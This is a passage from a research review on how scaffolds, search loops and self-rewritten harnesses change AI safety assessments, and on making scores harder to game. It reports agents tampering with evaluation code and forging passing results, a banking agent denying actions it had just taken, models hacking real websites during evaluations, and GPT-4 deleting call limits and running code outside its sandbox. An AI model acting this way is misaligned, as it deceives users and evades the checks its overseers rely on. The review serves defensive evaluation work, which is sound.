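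The near-zero average for the multi-agent scaffold also combines a large loss with smaller gains. On bias questions where the passage contains the answer, the critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly where the passage leaves the answer open, and the score on common misconceptions rose by 4 points. A follow-up experiment kept the number of calls at four and varied only the instructions. With a minimal instruction, each model's accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than 4 points from its direct score. With an aggressive instruction to look for bias, Mistral's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 66.7%, and the models as a group more often said that the answer was unknown when the passage gave it. A reviewer might have spotted these effects by reading the scaffold's prompts, but not by counting its calls.

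A safety score can rise even when a system becomes less safe in some respects. Map-reduce raised the refusal score by 8.4 points overall, but Llama's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. The benchmark has three times as many prompts that a model should answer as prompts it should refuse, so a model that refuses less can score higher. An assessor should ask for separate results on the two kinds of prompt.

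### Conduct rules in a simulated bank

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested models on acting on customers' accounts, which is very different from answering benchmark questions. It placed four open-weight models in a simulated retail bank, with tools for refunds, transfers and loan withdrawals and a manual of rules based largely on EU law. Each model handled 156 cases under each of five scaffolds, for 3,120 episodes in all. A program scored every episode from the agent's actions and messages, counting it as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

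The pipeline scaffold looks everything up in advance and asks the model for one structured decision. The tool loop lets the model do its own lookups. The other three scaffolds modify the tool loop: one has a second copy of the model review each action and message, one makes the agent search for the relevant rules, and one adds eighty entries of harmless customer history. The table gives the percentage of cases handled correctly.

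| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Reviewer | Rules by search | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 92.9 | 89.7 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

Qwen was the best of the four models under the reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules, a spread of 11.5 points. The scaffold made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1. Huyut leans towards concluding that scaffolds affect some models much more than others, but the formal test of that claim gave p = 0.07. If every scaffold affected all four models equally, differences this large would turn up in about 7% of such experiments. The effect on Qwen alone is much better established (p < 0.001). The changes in ranking are uncertain because the confidence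 intervals of neighbouring models overlap.

The reviewer is the closest thing to a search in either study. It can block an action and return the reason, and the agent may then try something else, so the scaffold works as a small retry loop that selects for actions the reviewer accepts. This selection reduced violations from 9.6% of episodes to 6.4%, and the agents did not fail to take required actions any more often. But the reviewer could not catch mistakes that it made too. Many violations involved counting the days in a 14-day withdrawal period, and on those cases agents were right 66.7% of the time with or without a reviewer.

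Huyut also found that in 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then explained that the deadline had passed. A safety result based only on the conversation transcripts would have counted these episodes as correct refusals. The denials were most common in the pipeline, at 41% of violations. There the model writes its list of actions before its message, and in several cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list. The scripted customer's second message was written as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denials, and Huyut treats the rate as approximate.

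The other studies that Huyut reviews have mixed results. One benchmark of coding agents found nearly identical rates of harmful violations under three frameworks, while another study found that the same model behaved differently in its vendor's scaffold than in a shared one. Huyut tested moderate-sized models with reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might count days correctly and depend less on its scaffold. Although most scaffolds are harmless, an assessor can't yet assume that any particular one is.

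### Stretching a clean result over a search loop

Neither study says how a result for the bare model should be adjusted when the scaffold keeps the best of many answers. For independent samples, arithmetic gives a worst case. If m answers from the bare model contain no harmful one, the true rate is probably below 3/m, at 95% confidence. If a harmful answer always gets the top score, best-of-n multiplies a small rate by about n. To claim that at most a share r of runs return a harmful answer, the assessor therefore needs about

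```
m = 3n / r
```

clean answers. For a limit of 1%, that is 300 answers when the product makes a single call and 30,000 when it keeps the best of 100. Few published safety tests sample one task that often.

Running the loop 300 times takes the same 30,000 calls, but reviewers have to check only the 300 winning answers. This test also requires no assumption about how harmful answers score, and it works for loops that show the model its earlier attempts, where the formula fails. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* models such feedback loops and concludes that they can cause optimization with harmful side effects even where no training signal rewards it. So if a product uses search, testing the search usually takes less work and is more informative than extending a result for the bare model.

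The bare result carries over well in one case, when the harm is unrelated to the score, because best-of-n then returns the harm exactly as often as a single call does. For example, a loop that selects programs for speed is unlikely to favour ones with rude comments but likely to favour ones that skip a slow security check. An assessor can test whether a harm is related to the score by scoring a few thousand answers from the bare model and comparing how often the harm occurs in the top tenth and in the rest. This test misses harms too rare to appear in the sample, so it is best suited to common, minor harms.

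### Whether safety analysis looks only at weights

The essay *When is misalignment just a bug* argues that aligning the base model is not enough, because a model that doesn't deceive might start to when a system puts it under strong optimization pressure. Developers' own frameworks no longer examine only the model's weights, but that narrow focus persists to some extent in how developers report results, and more so in the law.

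Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its thresholds by what AI systems can do, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons, and not by training compute. The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research has probably doubled the pace of progress. A model that needs a scaffold to do the work would presumably count, with the price of the scaffold's calls included in the cost. A search that did the research at 20 times a researcher's cost would then not meet the first condition.

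Training compute had a larger role in earlier versions of the policy. According to its change log, from October 2024 Anthropic was to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The second condition allowed for progress that needed no new training run. The same revision dropped a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. The replacement was a general requirement to match the effort expected of an adversary.

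Anthropic still reports by model. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and safeguards for each model in scope, and must produce an extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its policy doesn't specify which scaffolds to test or how much computation to use on each task, so a team could comply by testing either single answers or the best of 1,000.

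The evidence behind a rating may also be less exact than a threshold suggests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests. METR's review also mentions the possibility of the model filling an entry-level research job within three months "with modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". Questions like that take into account the system around the model, but a survey answer can't be tied to a particular search budget.

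Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closest to rejecting the weights as the unit of analysis. It defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*). By this definition, the same weights can be misaligned in one scaffold and not in another. This fits Vaid's finding that one model cheated in 7% of cases in one setting and 96% in another.

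This definition of misalignment misses some harms from search loops because, by Mowshowitz's account, it excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a model makes 500 sincere attempts to speed up a program, one of them accidentally leaves out a necessary check, and the loop keeps that one because it is the fastest. No single computation was misaligned, but the owner receives a dangerous program because the loop selected it. Mowshowitz reports a related objection from Nate Soares, that an AI that isn't misaligned in this sense could still do harm by setting up other agents carelessly. A risk report that adds up misaligned computations needs to account separately for harms that arise when a loop selects ordinary errors.

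Recent incidents have already led developers to pay more attention to the parts of the system outside the weights. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1, citing incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz writes that models in one evaluation mistakenly had open internet access on 141,006 occasions, that three incidents involved hacking real websites, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review. The access was a fault in the test environment, but the hacking also required a model that would use it. At OpenAI, an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company responded by tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions, and was preparing a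 new version of its framework for severe risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already treats elicitation as changing over time. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as saying that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The company plans to combine tests it can run often with occasional in-depth ones. This is the right principle for capability, and reassuring results about behaviour deserve the same suspicion.

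In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are kinds of harm, so a scaffold that made one of them easier to cause would matter under the framework even if the model's weights had not changed.

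Training compute matters more in the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, but the statutes also need criteria for which models they cover. SB 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk. Running a finished model 1,000 times per task adds nothing to either count, so a smaller model inside a search that uses a lot of compute can stay below the thresholds however capable the whole system becomes. An assessor therefore shouldn't take these thresholds as a measure of danger.

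Huyut notes that US guidance on model risk for banks, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that follows it has a procedure for validating its older statistical models, but that procedure does not cover the AI agent its customers use.

### What a safety claim should state

Because the documents leave the scaffold and the search budget open, the person making a claim has to fill them in. A claim about a system that searches should give:

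- the model's dated version, its provider and its reasoning setting;
- the scaffold's version and full prompts, including what it carries over from one call to the next;
- the tools, with their permissions and network access, and whether a rejected attempt can affect anything outside the test environment;
- the score, what the verifier reads to compute it, and the rule that uses it to choose;
- the search budget, meaning the number of candidates, rounds and retries, the tokens spent, and how many complete searches the owner runs before keeping the best;
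- the tasks, the number of runs, the failures found, and how the assessor looked for them.

The list should include prompts, because changing an instruction shifted Mistral's score on the bias questions by 22 points. It should also include the verifier's input, because a bank that read only its agents' messages would have missed a quarter of the violations.

Here is an invented example. "Model M, version of 3 November 2026, at high reasoning, ran in scaffold 4.2 with a compiler and no network access. The scaffold returned the fastest of 100 independent programs that passed test suite T. On 300 tasks drawn at random from the customer's own code, with one run each, no returned program failed the held-out tests. At 95% confidence, the failure rate on such tasks is below 1%." This claim is much narrower than "Model M is safe for optimizing code", but a reader can check it and can tell when it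 no longer applies, for instance after someone changes the scaffold.

The claim doesn't automatically extend to a smaller budget. If a few honest answers can outscore an exploit, the exploit is most likely to win at an intermediate number of samples, about 180 in the earlier example, so a clean result at 1,000 samples doesn't show that the system is safe at 200. If the owner can change the budget, the assessor should test several values and state the range. If customers can change it, or can call the model from their own code, the claim covers only those who leave the settings unchanged.

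## Making the score harder to game

When held-out tests show that a search has exploited its score, the developer can select less greedily, as HedgeTune and pessimistic selection do, or repair the score. Repairing the score is usually better because it removes the flaw, while less greedy selection only limits how often the search finds it. But any safeguard that helps decide which candidates survive becomes part of the score, and the search will then favour candidates that get past it.

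### Keeping the verifier out of reach

The simplest exploits change the verifier or copy its answers, so an engineer should start by moving both out of the agent's reach. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two defenses on three machine-learning tasks. In each task, an agent edited code to improve a model's test result, working in a folder that also held the evaluation script and test data. One defense computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code kept elsewhere. The other stopped the training code from reading the test data.

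Each lock closes only one route, so an attack script that tried both routes succeeded in every run with no locks or just one. It never succeeded with both locks.

Ordinary agents, asked only to improve the result, tampered with the evaluation in 50% of runs with each of the two small, older language models tested. Each figure pools two agent designs, so perhaps one design always tampered and the other never did. Using the clean copy necessarily cut successful tampering to zero, because the score no longer depended on the file the agents edited. Atinafu and Cohen recorded no attempts to read the test data, but their log can miss reads by other programs that the agent's code starts. Using both locks added about 2% to the running time when the agent changed nothing, and locking the evaluation added 25% to 31% with ordinary agents.

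A rule about which code a search may change is not reliable unless software enforces it. OpenEvolve lets developers mark the part of a program that the search may change, but it does not enforce the marks when the model submits its changes as edits. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), this gap allowed a search to change code that was meant to stay the same. The team had to discard that result and report an earlier program.

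Isolation is harder when grading requires running the agent's code, because that code can forge a passing report from inside the test environment. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that addresses this by running the code in one place and judging its output in another. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that a command can pick out every second letter of a string. SplitBench copies the agent's changed files into a fresh environment with no network access and runs the new command there on "abcdef". A separate program then checks the output against the expected answer, "ace", which only that program holds. Code that takes over the test environment can print that all tests passed, but this doesn't change the grade, and the expected answer isn't there to copy.

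Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing benchmark tasks to this format, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new grading agreed with the old on 98.7% of attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then had agents attack the converted tasks with access to all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of these attacks, and most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks. It also rejected all 429 prepared attacks, 230 of which had passed the original graders. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team admitted only conversions that had already rejected their own sets of attacks.

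A search loop can't fully copy this design. SplitBench sends the agent no results, but a search needs feedback on at least which candidate won, and each result reveals a little about the hidden answers. Tasks with a speed target were also among those that did not convert, and many search loops select for speed.

Isolation gives the search no new score to exploit because it doesn't rank candidates, but it leaves every weakness in the tests themselves. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much those weaknesses matter. They told models to pass 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench without doing the work. They tested the original verifiers, the same verifiers in a separate sandbox, and versions hardened by an automatic repair process. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed.

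| Type of attempt | Original | After isolation | After isolation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attack using published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the verifier's code in view | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempt | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Isolation stopped most of the published exploits but barely affected attackers who could read the verifier and see what it failed to check. A search loop falls between the first and third rows, because it usually can't read the verifier but receives a report from it after every attempt. Isolation can also help with speed scores. On KernelBench, where Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing into a separate process, Opus 5's unaided success rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1%.

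### Finding loopholes before the search does

The repair process in the table is a later version of the hacker-fixer loop from Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. (Zhong also led the ImpossibleBench study described earlier.) The loop uses three agents:

1. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round.
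2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the verifier to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

The loop stops after the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the run, which helps a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Fixers working on different tasks can share repairs.

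In an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, three frontier models were told to look for shortcuts but could not read the verifiers. They exploited loopholes in them on 323 tasks, or 16%. This is the share of tasks with a loophole the models could find, not the rate at which agents cheat without being told to.

The share also depends on how researchers count. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the published collection of these attacks, lists 331 tasks, and Zeng and colleagues later counted 409 of 1,860. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. All three papers report the same total of 3,632 attacks, so the increase probably doesn't come from new attacks.

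Zhong and colleagues hardened KernelBench's verifier using Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt 15 publicly reported exploits. Its success rate fell from 62% against the original verifier to 0% against the hardened one. When the attacking models had to devise their own exploits, the success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

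A search might still find exploits despite these zeros. An attack counted as a success only if the reported speed-up was at least twelvefold, but a search would also keep a kernel with a false gain of 20%. The attackers also wrote their kernels without seeing any scores, and the team graded the same kernels against every version of the verifier, whereas a search can adapt to each score. In the later study, attackers who could read the hardened KernelBench verifiers still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model.

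The loop is itself a search, and it exploited its own score. It scored each repair by whether the solver still passed, and to save computing, the KernelBench run used one fixed reference solution as the solver. Some repairs blocked a standard way of submitting custom code that the reference solution happened not to use, so the reference kept passing while the final verifier rejected every honest kernel from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. Counting blocked attacks would not reveal this fault, because a verifier that rejects everything also blocks every attack.

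The team then showed the fixer an honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This raised the acceptance rate for honest kernels to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, while the success rate of attacks stayed at 0%. But when the team relaxed the round-five verifier in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks rose from 0% to 61%, because much of that verifier's apparent security had come from rejecting everything.

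On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where a language model acted as solver, the results were more modest. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but the rate for exploits that people had devised fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76% to 65%. On one task, a new check rejected solutions that used a legitimate variation of the expected method. Some tasks can't be repaired this way because the verifier can't detect what matters, such as whether a file inside a container was securely erased or merely deleted.

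Zhong and colleagues estimate that all the runs and tests together cost about $5,000 in model calls. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight graphics chips for about 48 hours.

A hacker's failure to beat a verifier is weak evidence that the verifier is sound. In one KernelBench test, the hacker couldn't read the verifier and the fixers couldn't share repairs. The loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds, but Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its own attacks, the same rate as before.

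The later version of the loop protects honest solutions better. It reviews each repair and replays a stored collection of honest solutions, as well as asking for a fresh one. With these checks, 91.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 71.2% without them. Repeating the cycle also reduced successful attacks. After a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks, Opus 5's attacks without help succeeded 24.5% of the time, compared with 13.1% after five rounds of attack and repair. Ten more rounds lowered this rate by only one more percentage point, but they helped more against attackers who could read the verifier.

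It takes less work to have a model review the score once, before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes a critique agent whose prompt listed patterns that had led to reward hacking before. The agent caught common loopholes in advance, but reward hacking still often appeared during the search.

### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

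A single undetected exploit can take over an evolutionary search because high-scoring programs get more descendants. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that keeps up to five programs in each of five separate populations, or "islands". For 70% of new programs, Vesper picks a parent from the top fifth of an island by score, which is one program when the island is full. If that program is an exploit with an enormous score, it becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. Descendants that inherit the exploit also outrank every legitimate program. Vesper copies top scorers to neighbouring islands after every 50 programs, so the exploit can spread to all of them.

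Oved and colleagues saw such a takeover when they compared evolutionary systems. In the worst run of a task about scheduling database transactions, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had reached the exploit's score.

To prevent this, Vesper has a second agent read each candidate after scoring. If this inspector judges that the program exploits the evaluation instead of solving the problem, the program can't become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the circle-packing problem described earlier, with two runs per setting. The inspector flagged 7.8% of the programs from GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without inspection, the larger model's top recorded score exceeded 10 billion, although the best real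 packings score about 2.636.

A score cutoff can exclude such absurd results without an inspector. For the runs without inspection, the team dropped every score above 3 before reporting the best packing. That packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best with inspection, even though exploits could become parents throughout those runs. The paper claims that inspection improved the larger model's results, but its table doesn't support this.

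Inspection also used part of the fixed token budget. The larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs, and the smaller model's best score without a database fell from 2.63586 to 2.62721. The experiment had few runs, and several settings came close to the record on this problem, so it could easily have missed a benefit. A developer should still add a hard limit wherever mathematics or hardware provides one, and use the inspector to catch false scores that look plausible.

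An inspector easily becomes another score, because candidates then have to pass inspection as well as score highly. In the setting where Vesper's inspector flagged 7.8% of programs, it flagged an average of 26 per run. If an inspector misses 5% of exploits independently, at least one of 26 will get through in 74% of runs. To reduce that to 10% of runs, the inspector could miss only about one exploit in 250. In practice the misses won't be independent. An inspector that misses one kind of exploit will probably keep missing it, and the search can then build on that exploit.

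Bercovich and colleagues measured how well a language model can tell hacks from honest work. The model rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest run 97% of the time when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 92% of the time when it couldn't. Inspectors that see only the finished program are therefore likely to miss more hacks.

In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search for better coding-agent scaffolds directly optimized a safety measure and produced a false perfect score. On the 30 tasks used in the search, one variant's code appeared to work every time and block every attack, whereas the original scaffold's combined score was 46.7. The team now treats security as a separate objective and judges it on tasks outside the set being optimized. A developer can take a similar precaution with inspectors by using one during the search and a different one, or a person, to check the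 final winner.

### Keeping what the search learns in readable text

Reviewing the final result is easier if the search stores what it has learned as text. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, with prompt optimization, which changes only its instructions. They used a prompt optimizer called GEPA, which is a search loop. One model does a batch of tasks under the current instructions, and another reads the answers and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new version earns a higher reward on the same batch, the code tests it on further tasks and adds it to a pool. At the end, the code returns the version with the highest average reward.

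They tested both methods on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- In a quiz, half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- In a simulated chat, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.
- In a word puzzle, users asked the model to criticise its own solution, but honest criticism tended to lower its grade.

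Prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheat, while the models trained by reinforcement learning described it less consistently in their written reasoning. On the word puzzle, prompts with high cheating rates stated the cheat in 93% of cases, compared with 1% for the trained models' reasoning. But in those runs the optimizer had instructions to look for cheats. Without these instructions, only one of nine runs produced prompts with high cheating rates, and those prompts stated the cheat in 32% of cases.

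Text is also easy to edit. When Biddulph and Carroll told a language model exactly what the cheat was and had it delete the cheating instructions from the word-puzzle prompts, the cheating rate fell from 47% to 25%. With only a general definition of cheating, the rate fell to 43%. The model left in instructions such as one to omit criticism, because it hadn't been told that users had asked for criticism. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

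Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model doing the tasks as prompt optimization did. But on two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so a developer who insists on being able to read what the system has learned may have to accept a weaker system.

A prompt that contains no cheat doesn't prove that the system is honest. If the model already cheats without being told to, the cheat doesn't have to appear in the prompt. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised itself, whatever its prompt. The study used only cheats that need no step-by-step reasoning. For complicated coding exploits, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as revealing as a model's written reasoning, not necessarily more.

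Prompts can also encourage cheating without describing it. Some prompts still caused cheating after the editing model had removed the main instruction. One told the model that it was interacting with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. If a developer made the loop reject every prompt that a reviewer flagged and then try again, the loop would favour indirect cues like this one. The developer should therefore review the prompt only after the search has finished, and test the edited version for cheating before using it.

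## Reassessing a system whose scaffold is written by models

People wrote most of the search rules described above, so an assessor could read a rule once and rely on it until somebody edited it. Language models now write scaffolds too, and hand-written ones are becoming the exception. An automatic search can try 60 scaffolds in a few hours, so even a careful safety result may describe a version that the system no longer runs.

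### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, demonstrated the idea with GPT-4. They wrote a short "seed improver", which sends GPT-4 a program and its scoring function and uses best-of-n to pick an improved version. They then gave the improver its own source code to work on:

```
improver = seed improver
repeat T times:
    improver = improver(its own source code, score for improvers)
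```

An improver's score was the average score of the programs it produced for a practice task, predicting the labels of ten-bit strings from examples, some of which had wrong labels. GPT-4's weights stayed the same, but scores on fresh instances of the task rose over the first few rounds. Some rewritten improvers used beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and extends them. Others used genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine earlier programs. Someone who had approved a best-of-n loop could therefore have ended up running a search that builds on its best earlier attempts.

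One improver developed on the bit-string task also beat the seed on five new tasks. The score rose from 21% to 75% on random logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. The loop needed a capable model, since with GPT-3.5 the average score fell and only 12% of runs gained 3% or more.

Written safeguards often failed when the model rewrote the scaffold. The seed improver at first contained limits on the number of model calls, and GPT-4 often deleted them "for simplification". Where no code enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored higher, so the loop selected those programs. Of 10,000 separate revisions of the seed, 0.42% appeared to run code outside the sandbox, and adding a warning did not reduce the rate. At that rate, a search through 60 revisions would have a 22% chance of including at least one such attempt. Zelikman and colleagues also found a bug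 in their scoring function that gave one program an "accuracy" above 1,000%.

### How Meta-Harness searches for a scaffold

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave this job to a full coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The model that does the tasks stays frozen, and the agent, called the proposer, rewrites the scaffold around it:

1. The proposer looks through a folder that holds the code, scores and run logs of every earlier scaffold. It chooses what to open. In a search on command-line tasks it opened a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them code and 40% logs.
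2. It forms a theory of why runs failed and writes new scaffolds. Each is a single Python file that controls the prompts, retrieval, memory and order of model calls.
3. Fixed code checks that each file fits the required interface, runs it on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder.
4. After about 20 rounds, the code returns every scaffold that no other scaffold matches or beats on all measures, such as accuracy and prompt length. The team picks one by its score on the search tasks and then runs the test tasks, whose results the proposer never sees.

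The code keeps working scaffolds even when they score low, so the proposer can return to any of them. The model decides where to search, but the outer code still computes the score that determines the winner.

On text classification, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the proposer could read logs, and 41.3% when it could read only code and scores. But one evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs. With that much feedback, Gallego's limit on how far feedback can inflate a score no longer rules out any amount of inflation, so checking the search score with a separate test is even more important than usual.

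On test examples from the same three classification datasets, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-written one. Its lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9 on nine datasets the search had not used. On 200 new olympiad-level mathematics problems, a scaffold that retrieves solved examples raised accuracy by 4.7 points over no retrieval, averaged over five models, but it beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points.

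The result on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is the weakest evidence because Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the final test. With Opus 4.6, the new scaffold passed 76.4%, against 74.7% for the hand-written scaffold that the search started from, a lead of about one and a half tasks. The team did check the code for task-specific text, and the main change does not seem tailored to these tasks. Before the first model call, the scaffold lists the installed software and files and adds the list to the prompt.

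### Whether the gains reach new tasks

In July 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a similar method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), on a corrected version of the same benchmark (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*). They evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 others and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after the scaffolds were evolved. One task is worth about 3 points in a single run, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

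On the full benchmark, when the tests were available to pick the best attempt, five independent attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks, and five attempts with evolving scaffolds solved 79.0%. An owner who has a reliable check may do just as well by sampling more as by searching for better scaffolds.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, asked what the gains consist of. They built two more versions for comparison. One was the original scaffold with as much computation as the evolved one, and the other was the evolved scaffold with its detected shortcuts removed. They then divided the gain into three parts:

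```
extra computation = original at the larger budget − original
overfitting       = evolved − evolved without shortcuts
remainder         = evolved without shortcuts − original at the larger budget
```

A Meta-Harness search raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by 27.1 points. About 6 points came from overfitting, 6 from extra computation and the other 15 from neither. Across 21 combinations of model, task and method with significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

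In a simulated household, all five scaffolds evolved by Meta-Harness reached 100% on the search tasks. The scaffold for the smallest model grew from 66 lines to 503 and contained a table of where objects are usually found. It never called the model, so an assessor could not have learned anything about that system by testing the weights.

Ding and colleagues call the remainder an upper bound on improvement that generalizes, because their audit can miss shortcuts. That caution is necessary because in two of the four Meta-Harness searches on SWE-bench, the remainder was the entire gain, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

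A held-out test can also be too similar to the search tasks. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a benchmark built on US Treasury documents, in which the line after a statement of units, such as "millions of dollars", begins a table in 95% of cases. A scaffold that tells the model to look just above each table will do well on new questions about the same documents but may fail on documents with another layout. On 21 held-out programming tasks, an evolved scaffold's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81 when the team changed only the formatting of the bug reports and the order of fields in the tools' output. The difference equals one task in 21, so it supports the warning but doesn't show how common the problem is.

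Other searches have produced gains that carry over to tasks not used in the search. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a filter that accepts only edits unrelated to any particular task. After a search on 50 tasks, the resulting scaffold passed 60.4% of 450 others, compared with 54.7% for AHE. The starting scaffold had passed 51.8% of all 500. *DarwinX* (2026) provides weaker evidence because it used only 41 held-out tasks, of which the evolved scaffold solved 28 and the original solved 25.

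The largest held-out gain comes from a benchmark built to measure how well models improve scaffolds. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let nine models rewrite a scaffold using 160 visible tasks, then tested the results on 448 hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a human-engineered scaffold. Most of the gain was on web research, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5, while office work rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. The starting scaffold offered little more than a shell, so the models had many standard components to add. The team had also removed tasks on which better scaffolds did not help, which makes the gain larger than it would be on an ordinary mixture of work.

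Scaffold search may help most where the original scaffold lacks something that many tasks need, which would reconcile these results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports the expected pattern for one evolved scaffold, whose gain was largest on the three tasks used in the search, carried over to similar tasks, and did not clearly extend to unrelated ones. An assessor should therefore trust a gain only for the kind of work it has been tested on.

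Some agents now rewrite their scaffolds while they work. In Wang and colleagues' later experiments, agents playing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games could change their own memory, tools and instructions during a game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could make these changes and 43.3 when it could not. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2 and 21.1, respectively. The tools the agents wrote included one that compares successive screens. Each game ended with a different scaffold that had not existed when the run began.

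### How search results get into the weights

A search loop produces scored examples that a developer can use to train the model. The developer can train it to give the winning answers directly, or train it while it works inside the scaffold. Either way, the new model may do in one call what used to require a search, and it may also have learned the exploits that the search rewarded.

The Darwin Agent Team (2026), in *HarnessX*, used the same runs for both purposes. In each round, the model attempts a set of tasks, and a fixed verifier scores each run. One process reads the logs and edits the scaffold. Another groups all recent runs of the same task, including runs under older scaffolds, and gives each run a training weight of

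```
(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation
```

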